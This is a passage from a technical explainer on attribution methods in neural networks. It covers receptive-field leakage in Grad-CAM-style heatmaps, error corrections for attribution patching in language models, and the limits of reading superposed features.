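The pixels that can affect a position form its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of these pixels have very little influence. A pixel at the centre of the field has far more routes through the layers to the position than a pixel at the edge. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the gradient of the position's activation with respect to each pixel, and called the area where this gradient isn't negligible the effective receptive field.

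The simplest case is a stack of n convolutional layers in which every layer adds up k by k neighbouring values with equal weights. Tracing the gradient back through one layer spreads it evenly over k neighbours in each direction, and tracing it through n layers repeats this n times. For k = 2, the result along one row of pixels is the binomial coefficients. In general it approaches a bell curve as n grows, by the same central limit theorem that makes the total of many dice rolls bell-shaped, with

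standard deviation = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 ) pixels.

With k = 3 and 20 layers, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the figures are 161 and about 7.3. Quadrupling the depth makes the receptive field about four times as wide but only doubles the width of the effective receptive field, which takes up a smaller share of the full field as depth increases.

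Real networks don't have equal weights, but Luo and colleagues showed that for random weights the variance of the gradients has the same bell shape. This also holds with ReLUs, assuming that their on-off pattern is independent of the weights. In their simulations the effective size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Training also increases the effective size. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, with a receptive field 505 pixels across, the effective receptive field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after.

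The bell curve is in effect a cross-talk function, since it gives every pixel's contribution to one position. It also shows that heatmap cells can be misleading. The street-scene network shrinks its input by a factor of 16, so a heatmap would show each position's credit on a square 16 pixels wide, although the position draws on a region about nine times as wide. In the masked VGG network, the lowest usable pixel rows lie at the edge of the receptive fields, so their influence is probably slight. Some of HiResCAM's extra blank area may therefore be less of an error than it looks, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

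### Enlarging a coarse map

Step 6 adds more blur. Suppose HiResCAM's correct scores of (4, 0) are enlarged so that each position is four pixels wide. Copying the scores gives 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. Linear interpolation, the usual choice, gives 4, 4, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, which moves an eighth of the credit to the idle position. On a 7 by 7 map enlarged 32 times, the transition between two neighbouring positions is 32 pixels long. This is probably why HiResCAM's heatmaps for the masked network only become blank at row 89, although the connected positions end at row 80.

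Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*, argue that interpolation is the wrong tool because it was designed to make photographs look smooth. They want each cell to keep its total credit, pixels in more important parts of the image to get more of it, and the result in one cell not to depend on the scores of its neighbours. They prove that the common forms of interpolation meet none of these requirements. Their replacement divides the image into segments, gives each segment a score between 0 and 1 for its importance to the prediction, and shares out the credit within a cell:

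credit of pixel x = total of the cell × exp(s_x/ε) ÷ Σ_y exp(s_y/ε)

Here s_x is the score of the segment that contains pixel x, the sum runs over all pixels y in the same cell, and ε controls how strongly the scores affect the result. If a cell has a total of 16 and contains two dog pixels (score 0.9) and two grass pixels (score 0.1), then with ε = 0.4 the dog pixels get about 7 each and the grass pixels about 1 each.

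On synthetic images of simple shapes, where the correct region is known, the heatmap's overlap with that region rose from 0.79 with linear interpolation to 0.86 with the new method. It rose to 0.96 with perfect segment scores, so a good part of the remaining error comes from the segment scores. Buono and colleagues also tested three classifiers on three sets of photographs, measuring infidelity, the squared error in using the heatmap to predict how the output changes when the image is altered. Infidelity fell in all nine combinations of classifier and photo set, by factors ranging from about 6 to about 12,000.

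I don't think these figures show that the method fixes leakage. It keeps each cell's total, so if Grad-CAM gives 2 each to a working position and an idle one, the idle position still has its 2 afterwards. (A variant moves credit between cells according to the segment scores, but it no longer meets the first requirement.) The method also treats each cell as the receptive field of its score, while real receptive fields are much wider and overlap. A crisp outline along the dog's back comes from the segmentation, so it isn't evidence that the network located the edge that precisely.

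### Tests on grids of images

The masked network shows leakage in one constructed case. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* tests for leakage across many methods, using the image grids described earlier as a coarse point-spread test. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extend the tests to seven convolutional networks. The grids are 2 by 2, and the network classifies each image in them with at least 99% confidence. The score counts only positive credit, and a uniform heatmap gets 0.25.

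The test on the intact grid is called GridPG. DiFull disconnects the images by passing each one through the convolutional layers separately and then giving it its own classifier. DiPart only partly disconnects them. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classifier pools only the positions above its own image, so other images can affect it only through overlapping receptive fields. DiPart and DiFull gave similar results.

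For DiFull and DiPart, the researchers put two images of the same class in opposite corners. When they attributed the top-left classifier's output, Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although the bottom-right image couldn't have affected that output. Most other class activation maps made the same error, but Layer-CAM, which doesn't average the gradients, avoided it. The wrongly credited image is as far from the top-left one as the grid allows, which fits the flat point-spread function of the simple example. Grad-CAM did better on GridPG, where the network pools over the whole grid and averaging the gradients does less damage.

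Methods that cover parts of the image leak credit for other reasons. RISE applies random masks and credits the pixels that were visible when the class score was high. An irrelevant pixel that happens to share masks with an important one gets the same credit. On DiFull, RISE's heatmaps were noisy for about half the images. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records the drop in the score. It did well on DiFull, but slightly worse at later layers, where the patch is large compared with the map and often straddles two images. Credit then leaks between adjacent positions. A smaller patch would reduce this leakage but require more runs.

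Blurring a heatmap can also raise its score on the grid tests. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues applied wide Gaussian smoothing to heatmaps from integrated gradients at the input, which had scored poorly on GridPG. The smoothed heatmaps beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, because noisy positive and negative values cancelled out. Smoothing also spread some credit across the borders between images, and the DiFull scores fell a little. A method can therefore score higher at localising large targets while leaking more credit over short distances.

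Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2025) attribute unspecific heatmaps to the common practice of explaining the raw score of a single class. A patch of fur may raise the scores for both "dog" and "wolf", so it gets credit for "dog" even though it doesn't help distinguish the two. Comparing the credit across several classes improved results on grid tests and other standard checks by up to a factor of two, for 18 methods and 7 network designs.

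### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in 2026

Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, but many current image models are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so a single attention layer can move information from one side of the image to the other.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, published a comparison in August 2026 of 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer or hybrid designs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured localisation in two ways. The Pointing Game checks whether the highest point of the heatmap falls inside a rectangle around the object. These rectangles are large and central, so a random point succeeds about 61% of the time. The energy score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the object's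 exact outline, and a random heatmap gets 0.18. Grad-CAM's results were:

| Network | How it mixes positions | Pointing Game | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention across the whole image | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 |
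| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Heatmaps with perfect scores in the Pointing Game can still spread well beyond the object. On Swin-B, the peak is always inside the rectangle, yet almost half of the heatmap's total lies outside the object. None of the six methods with an energy score got above 0.60 on any network. One reason is that several of these networks end in a coarse 7 by 7 map, and cells 32 pixels wide can't follow the outline of a dog's leg.

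On the EfficientViT networks, Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object. These networks use linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention but still connects every position to every other. In 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final features varied much less across the image than Swin's, with a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56. They attribute the failure to linear attention. This is plausible, but the eight networks also range in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of linear attention.

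A method's performance on one network architecture only weakly predicts its performance on another. When methods were ranked by the Pointing Game, the rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM++, for example, scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on ViT-B/16. It computes its weights by dividing by a combination of second and third derivatives. When attention links all the tokens, that combination can come close to zero, which makes the weights erratic.

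Both localisation scores assume that credit belongs on the object. The masked VGG network and DiFull guarantee that certain regions have no influence, but a hand-drawn outline doesn't guarantee this for the area outside it. Swin, for example, ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so averaging the gradients loses no information at its last layer, and Grad-CAM's off-object credit there can't come from step 3. Some of that credit comes from the coarse grid and the enlargement, and the rest may come from the features themselves.

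### Credit on background tokens

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, June 2026) examines those features directly. Averaging a network's final features and then applying a linear layer gives the same result as applying the layer at each position and averaging the outputs, so the layer can also be used to predict a class at each position separately. Karjauv did this for five ImageNet classifiers and counted the images in which at least one position outside the object's bounding box predicted the object's class.

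For the transformers Swin and MaxViT, this happened in 89.2% and 90.3% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%. The background positions had evidently contained information about the object, which attention had presumably brought there. The figures for convolutional networks started lower, between 34.5% and 55.3%, and fell less, to between 24.6% and 34.7%.

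These percentages need careful interpretation because a single background position is enough for an image to count, and the classifiers have no "background" class, so they must assign every patch of grass to some object. Covering the object can also create evidence for its class. In a photograph of a garden spider, some positions on the web switched from "spider web" to "garden spider" once a mask hid the spider. Karjauv then removed the spider with an image editor, and the web positions predicted "spider web", but adding the same mask to the edited image made some of them switch again. Some of the predictions that remain after the object is covered may therefore be responses to the mask.

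Context also matters, since a kitchen may suggest a refrigerator even when the refrigerator is hidden. Karjauv repeated the test on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using ten networks trained without class labels, each with a linear classifier added. Covering the objects lowered the background figure by only 5 to 23 percentage points, and it stayed above 50% for every network.

Whether credit on a background token is leakage depends on whether the claim is about the token or the image patch beneath it. Suppose a transformer has one token for a dog's muzzle, which starts with 4 units of evidence for "dog", and one for grass, which starts with none. Attention then splits the evidence equally between them, so the final activations are (2, 2), and the output is their sum. HiResCAM at the last layer gives (2, 2), the same scores that Grad-CAM gave the earlier two-position network. Ablating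 the second position changed nothing in that network, but ablating the grass token at the last layer here removes half of the output, so its score is correct as a claim about the token.

It would be a mistake to lay the same score over the photograph and conclude that the network relied on the grass, because covering the grass would leave the output at 4. To find out which parts of the picture mattered, one has to intervene on the picture or score the tokens at an early layer, before attention has mixed them. But gradients at an early layer are noisy, like the input gradients that performed so badly in GridPG, and gradient scores have further problems when many later components interact.

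## Interacting components: gradient scores and attribution patching

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with a unit's activation. Patching often changes the activation by a large amount, so the size of the error depends on how the output curves between the original and patched activations.

Let M(a) be the output, such as "Paris minus Rome", as a function of one unit's activation a, with the other inputs to the later layers held fixed. If a patch changes the activation by δ, exact activation patching measures

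Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor series for this difference, which is gradient · δ. Zhang and Wang write out what it omits:

Δ − gradient · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. For a single neuron, δᵀHδ is the second derivative times δ². In the Eiffel Tower example, a neuron with a gradient of 0.5 and a change of 1 got a score of 0.5. If its second derivative is 0.4, the true effect is about 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 × 1² = 0.7. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the patch. Doubling the patch doubles the score, quadruples the main error, and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

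### Credit that belongs to a pair

When several units change together, the expansion contains a second kind of term. If g_i is the gradient at unit i, then to second order

joint effect ≈ Σ_i ( g_i · δ_i + ½ δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i ) + Σ_{i<j} δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j.

Omitting an H_ii term, which involves only one unit, makes that unit's score the wrong size, and a better estimate can fix this. Each H_ij term involves two units, so a list of scores for single units has no entry for it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the same quantity for connections without derivatives, as the joint effect of patching two connections minus the sum of their individual effects.

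The simplest case is the earlier example of a product, M(a, b) = ab, with both activations rising from 0 to 1. The gradient for a is b, and the gradient for b is a. Both are 0 at the start, so attribution patching gives each activation a score of 0, although the output rises by 1. Gradients taken at the end give each a score of 1, which adds up to twice the total change. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from start to end. Both gradients rise evenly from 0 to 1 along this line, so each activation gets a score of 0.5.

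Each of the three answers is right for a different question. Patching a single unit into a run where both are at 0 changes nothing, so 0 is correct. Removing a single unit from a run where both are at 1 lowers the output by 1, so 1 is correct. Scores of 0.5 are a fair way to divide a total change of 1 between two units that play equal parts. But only the pair term shows that the units need each other, and here it is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the whole effect. H_aa and H_bb are both zero, so the single scores contain no size error.

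Two other outputs have the same total change, and both units get the same score in every case, which shows how much a single score leaves out.

| Output | Effect of adding one unit at (0, 0) | Effect of removing one unit at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab (both units needed) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a + b − ab (either unit is enough) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2 (independent contributions) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

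Patching in both directions can distinguish these networks even though integrated gradients can't. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse how the two directions differ in transformers. The effect of removing a unit equals the effect of adding it plus an interaction between the unit and everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it. They prove that this interaction is the pair term δ_MᵀH̄δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the unit, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is an average Hessian.

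The interaction is small when the two prompts are nearly the same, because both changes are then small. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 small (correlation 0.996). On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. A head's rank in GPT-2 XL on this task therefore depends heavily on which run the experimenter starts from. Attribution patching also requires this choice, because its gradient comes from one of the two runs.

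Integrated gradients also comes in two easily confused versions. One moves a single head's activation along the line and holds everything else fixed. With enough steps it converges on the exact effect of patching that head, and in the product example it gives 0 and 0 even with one step. The other moves all heads at once and gives 0.5 and 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, Zhang and Wang calculate that the first version with ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and that a whole task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. The second version takes only ten passes per prompt, which helps to explain its popularity, but it mixes each unit's own effect with its interactions.

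### Earlier fixes for misjudged sizes

Most proposed corrections fix individual scores that are too large or too small. *AtP* identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important units. The first involves attention weights, which a head computes by applying the softmax function to its attention scores, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The first position's weight is then 0.9997, so close to the maximum of 1 that the gradient is almost zero. If a patch makes the two scores equal, the gradient gives an estimated fall of about 0.003, but the weight actually falls to 0.5.

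In the second situation, a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1, an error of only 11%, the unit's total score becomes zero.

The improved method, AtP*, addresses both problems. When it scores a query or key, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the computation after it. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellations, it runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. In tests on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, both changes reduced the number of important units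 missed. The second helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because exact cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes credit backwards through a network using a separate rule for each type of layer. Some rules treat an input-dependent quantity, such as an attention weight, as a constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that relevance patching changes only the backward pass, so it needs no more computation than attribution patching.

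Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification, a standard task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Because the method treats attention weights as constant, it gives no credit to a unit that matters only by changing where a head attends.

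### Curvature in the rest of the network

The size error depends mostly on how later layers respond to the patch, rather than on the neuron's own activation function f. If f were the main source, the error would be about ½f″(z)δ² for an input z. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network exceeded this local curvature by 2 to 66 times across three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting scores with the local value produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction, so a neuron's activation function is little help in judging whether to trust its score.

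The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the score. H would be enormous for a large model, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates gradient · δ to get Hδ without building H. The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching. When δ is too large for one correction, a multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

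The same term provides a warning before anyone runs an exact patch:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| ÷ (2 × |attribution-patching score|)

Despite its name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. The neuron with a score of 0.5 and a correction of 0.2 has a value of 0.4. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose scores were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. Flagging is much more accurate after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest effects, because a tiny denominator can inflate their values.

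Across all attention heads, the one-step correction reduced the median error from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For neurons scored before their activation function, it reduced the error from 35.4% to 15.6% in Pythia-2.8B. It made little difference for neurons scored after the activation function, where the error was already about 4 to 6%. The results for the five most important heads are less flattering. These errors are percentages of the range of true effects:

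| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual completion, even five steps leave most of the error. Integrated gradients for one head at a time, which should converge to the exact answer, also left an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B after ten steps. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly along the patch for a few steps to approximate. The scores of the most important heads are still inaccurate on factual completion.

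More accurate effect sizes can still improve a unit's place in a ranking. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated words in the indirect-object task, has the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, 0.765. Attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, and overlap with the true top 20 rose from 95% to 100%. On the task about later years, the five-step version raised overlap with the true top five from 70% to 83%. The ranking of all 144 heads on the indirect-object task hardly changed, so the correction helps mainly near the cut-off between the heads a researcher keeps and those they discard.

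None of this corrects the pair terms. At (1, 1) in the product example, the reliability score is 0, so both scores count as trustworthy. Each is trustworthy for removing one unit, but their sum is twice the effect of removing both. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that joint patches add these terms and say that measuring them takes on the order of n² Hessian products for n units. Fewer may be enough, because one product gives a whole row of H. If every head's change is a separate variable, 144 products should cover all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small for one prompt.

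Batching the correction can also add pair terms unintentionally. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that multiplies H by the changes of all heads at once and then takes each head's part of the result. Implemented as described, this adds half of every pair term to each of the two heads involved. In the product example, starting from (0, 0), it would change both single effects from the correct value of 0 to 0.5. The measured errors still fell, so the pair terms may have been small in most of their tests. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes how to cancel the pair terms by randomly flipping the sign of each unit's change and averaging over many repetitions.

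### Learning the error from a few exact patches

That paper, from October 2026, also offers Guided-AP, a correction that needs no second derivatives. It relies on the observation that many units' errors have the same sign within a single prompt. The method sorts the units by the size of their scores, exactly patches a small sample from each part of the list, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.5, it adds 0.02. It uses its remaining exact patches on the units with the highest scores.

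On neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than a method that spent the same computing time only on checking the highest scores. The sample used to find the median error has to be representative. Taking the median from the highest-scoring units instead nearly doubled the total error on two of the three tasks, because those units have unusual errors.

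Adding the same number to every unmeasured score doesn't change the order of those scores, unless they are ranked by absolute size. It can give credit to a unit that does nothing; for example, a neuron with a correct score of 0 gets 0.02. The method already found nearly all of the ten largest effects without the shift, so the shift mostly improves the estimates of how much credit the remaining units get, rather than helping to locate the important ones.

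A second version learns a separate error for each unit from earlier prompts of the same task. It reduced the error for average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but increased the error on the indirect-object task by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect the increase arose because the learning data favoured prompts on which a unit had a high score. Where the correction helps, it saves more computation than it took to learn after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Like the Hessian correction, it improves estimates of what each unit does alone, and the researchers warn that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will behave like the model.

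### When attention moves to another position

Attention often creates the situation in the second row of the earlier table, where either unit is enough. The weights of an attention head must sum to 1, so when a patch removes one position, softmax redistributes its weight among the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate this with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values (the information the head copies from them) are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Removing either of the first two positions gives the other all the weight, so the output is still 1. Removing both makes the output 0.

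The gradient disappears for the same reason. If s_j is the weight of position j and g_j is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to the attention score of position j is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

Positions with similar values have similar gradients g, so the differences between them are close to zero. Positions with different values have little weight, so they add little to the sum. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before. The gradient for the first position is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005, although the first two positions together produce nearly the whole output.

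This is the opposite of leakage, since positions that contribute to the output lose credit and no position that doesn't contribute gains it. Earlier components that help the head attend to those positions lose credit too. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact count depends on their thresholds, but removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Features that duplicate each other can hide each other's importance in the same way.

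Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three rules of the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

1. **Softmax.** GIM recalculates the attention weights at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by a number above 1 before applying softmax. This makes the weights more even. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues used, the weights in the example become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The formula then gives 0.031 for the first position, about six times as much as before.
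2. **Normalisation.** Transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. Removing one contribution makes the rescaling amplify the rest, which hides part of the loss. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.
3. **Products.** Where the network multiplies two quantities, GIM halves the gradient.

The third rule addresses the double counting in the product example by halving the gradient. Edin and colleagues take an input X = 3 that feeds both factors, 4X and 5X. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180 and falls to 0 when X is 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360, which halving corrects. Here a single unit controls both factors, so the error is in the size of that unit's score. If two separate units supply the factors, as a and b do in M(a, b) = ab, halving turns their removal effects of 1 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.5. These scores divide the joint effect reasonably but no longer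 give the effect of removing either unit. Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component feeds one factor more than the other.

### What the benchmark gains measure

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, replaces the activations on all others, and measures how well the remaining circuit performs. Its CPR measure is the average share of the full model's performance recovered by circuits of different sizes. Over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching for connections.

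A value above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against that answer. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that CPR rewards this overshoot. GIM is only about as good as integrated gradients on another measure, CMD, which penalises any departure from the full model's performance. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come from separating helpful from harmful connections, because CPR, unlike CMD, uses the signs of the scores. GIM's CPR result is therefore good evidence that it finds connections that support the answer, but weaker evidence that its circuits match how the model normally works.

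Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the exact effects of patching single heads. For the five most important heads, GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. It did better in another of their comparisons, on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Its poor results for the top heads are not surprising, since GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several attention scores change together. Edin and colleagues say this is the right target only if a patch would change those scores together, and they assume it always would.

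### Scoring sets of heads

Single scores can hide interactions between components, as in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Its name mover heads copy the answer to the output, and backup heads take over if the name movers are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of patching each group. The name movers scored only 0.14 and the backups 0.74, because the backups compensated for the name movers. When the researchers held later components at their original values to prevent this, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

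Adding up effects fails on a larger scale too. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. *AtP* patches random subsets of the remaining units to estimate how large an effect its method may have missed, but even this estimate is unbiased only if the units don't interact.

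Testing every subset of the 144 heads is impossible, so JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, learns which subsets to test. It draws sets of heads at random, patches each set as a whole, and holds some of the later heads at their original values. It then makes heads in sets with large effects more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, which exposes heads that matter only in combination. They shrink during training, which helps separate the important heads from the rest. In tests on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this approach worked better on every measure than training with one head at a time.

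JuntaLearner still ranks heads individually. A head can rank highly because of its combined effect with other heads, which is an advantage over attribution patching, but the ranking doesn't show which other heads are involved.

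## Features that point in similar directions

A gradient score can also be wrong because the activation used to compute it is inaccurate. The network computes a neuron's activation directly, but researchers have to estimate a learned feature's activation from a vector that sums many features. If two features point in similar directions, the estimate can assign some of one feature's activity to the other, even when everything later in the network is linear.

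### Projection and its resolution matrix

Suppose a layer's activations have m dimensions and represent d features. Feature i has a direction f_i, which is a vector of length 1, and a strength z_i. The activation vector is then

x = z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + … + z_d f_d = Dz,

where D is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The simplest way to estimate a feature's strength is to project x onto its direction, which means taking the dot product f_i · x. Doing this for every feature at once multiplies x by Dᵀ, which is D with its rows and columns swapped. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, write the result as

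estimate = Dᵀx = DᵀDz = Gz, where G = DᵀD.

This is the brain researchers' equation ŝ = Rs without the noise and with G in place of R, so G is the resolution matrix of projection. Its entry (i, j) is the overlap between features i and j. Overlap is symmetric, so each feature's point-spread function is the same as its cross-talk function.

In a two-dimensional example with features f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (0.8, 0.6) and f3 = (0, 1), the overlap is 0.8 between f1 and f2, 0.6 between f2 and f3, and 0 between f1 and f3. When only f1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto each feature gives (1, 0.8, 0), so f2 seems to be active at 0.8 although it is absent.

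One can try to undo the overlaps with a different linear method. Of all linear methods, the pseudo-inverse has the resolution matrix closest to the identity matrix in total squared error. It is equivalent to minimum-norm estimation without noise. The table compares it with the earlier linear method and with a rule that keeps only the largest projection.

| Active features (strength 1) | Projection | Pseudo-inverse | Largest projection only |
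|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0.8, 0) | (0.68, 0.40, −0.24) | (1, 0, 0) |
| f2 | (0.8, 1, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) | (0, 1, 0) |
| f3 | (0, 0.6, 1) | (−0.24, 0.30, 0.82) | (0, 0, 1) |
| f1 and f3 | (1, 1.4, 1) | (0.44, 0.70, 0.58) | (0, 1.4, 0) |

The pseudo-inverse improves only modestly on projection. When f1 is active, the false reading for f2 falls from 80% to 59% of the reading for f1, but the reading for f3, which was correct under projection, is now −0.24. When f2 is active, all three readings are exactly half of what projection gives, so they are no more specific.

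The pseudo-inverse's diagonal entries, 0.68, 0.5 and 0.82, add up to 2, the number of dimensions. For d features whose directions span an m-dimensional space, the entries always add up to m, so the pseudo-inverse recovers on average m/d of a feature's own strength. Separating three features perfectly would require a sum of 3. No other linear method can separate them perfectly either, because f2 equals 0.8 × f1 + 0.6 × f3, so a linear method that read f1 and f3 correctly would have to report f2 as a mixture of them.

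### How small the overlaps can be

These three directions are an unfortunate choice, and a network could arrange them better, but only up to a point. G has at most m eigenvalues that aren't zero, and they add up to d, the sum of its diagonal. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries of G, and it is smallest when every one of the m eigenvalues is d/m. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

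mean squared overlap ≥ (d − m) ÷ (m(d − 1)).

This is a form of the Welch bound, published in 1974. The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, so the same floor applies to it. For three features in two dimensions, the floor is 0.25, so at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more (ignoring the sign). Three directions 120 degrees apart reach this limit.

Miller and colleagues use a dictionary of 65,536 features for the language model Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. For these sizes, the bound allows a typical overlap of about 0.02. One active feature therefore causes a small false reading in nearly all the others, and the squares of these readings add up to at least d/m − 1, or about 27, on average, compared with 1 for the square of the correct reading. A ranking would still put the right feature first, but a total over a large group of features could consist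 mostly of false readings. The pseudo-inverse wouldn't help much, since it would give the average feature only 3.5% of its own strength.

### What an encoder gains from sparsity

Linear methods must handle every possible combination of features, but only a few features are active on any given input. Sparse autoencoders make use of this. The type that Miller and colleagues use, called TopK, computes a reading for each feature from learned weights, keeps the K highest readings and sets the rest to zero. The last column of the table shows the results of the same procedure with plain projections and K = 1. It separates all three features perfectly in two dimensions if only one is active at a time. When f1 and f3 are both active, only f2 has a nonzero reading, even though it is absent.

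A theorem from signal processing, which Miller and colleagues restate with a proof, shows how many active features are safe. If the largest overlap between any two features is μ, and x is a sum of K features with

K < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other combination of K or fewer features gives the same x. In the example μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the guarantee covers one active feature. With two it really does fail, because

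f1 + f3 = (1, 1) = 1.25 × f2 + 0.25 × f3.

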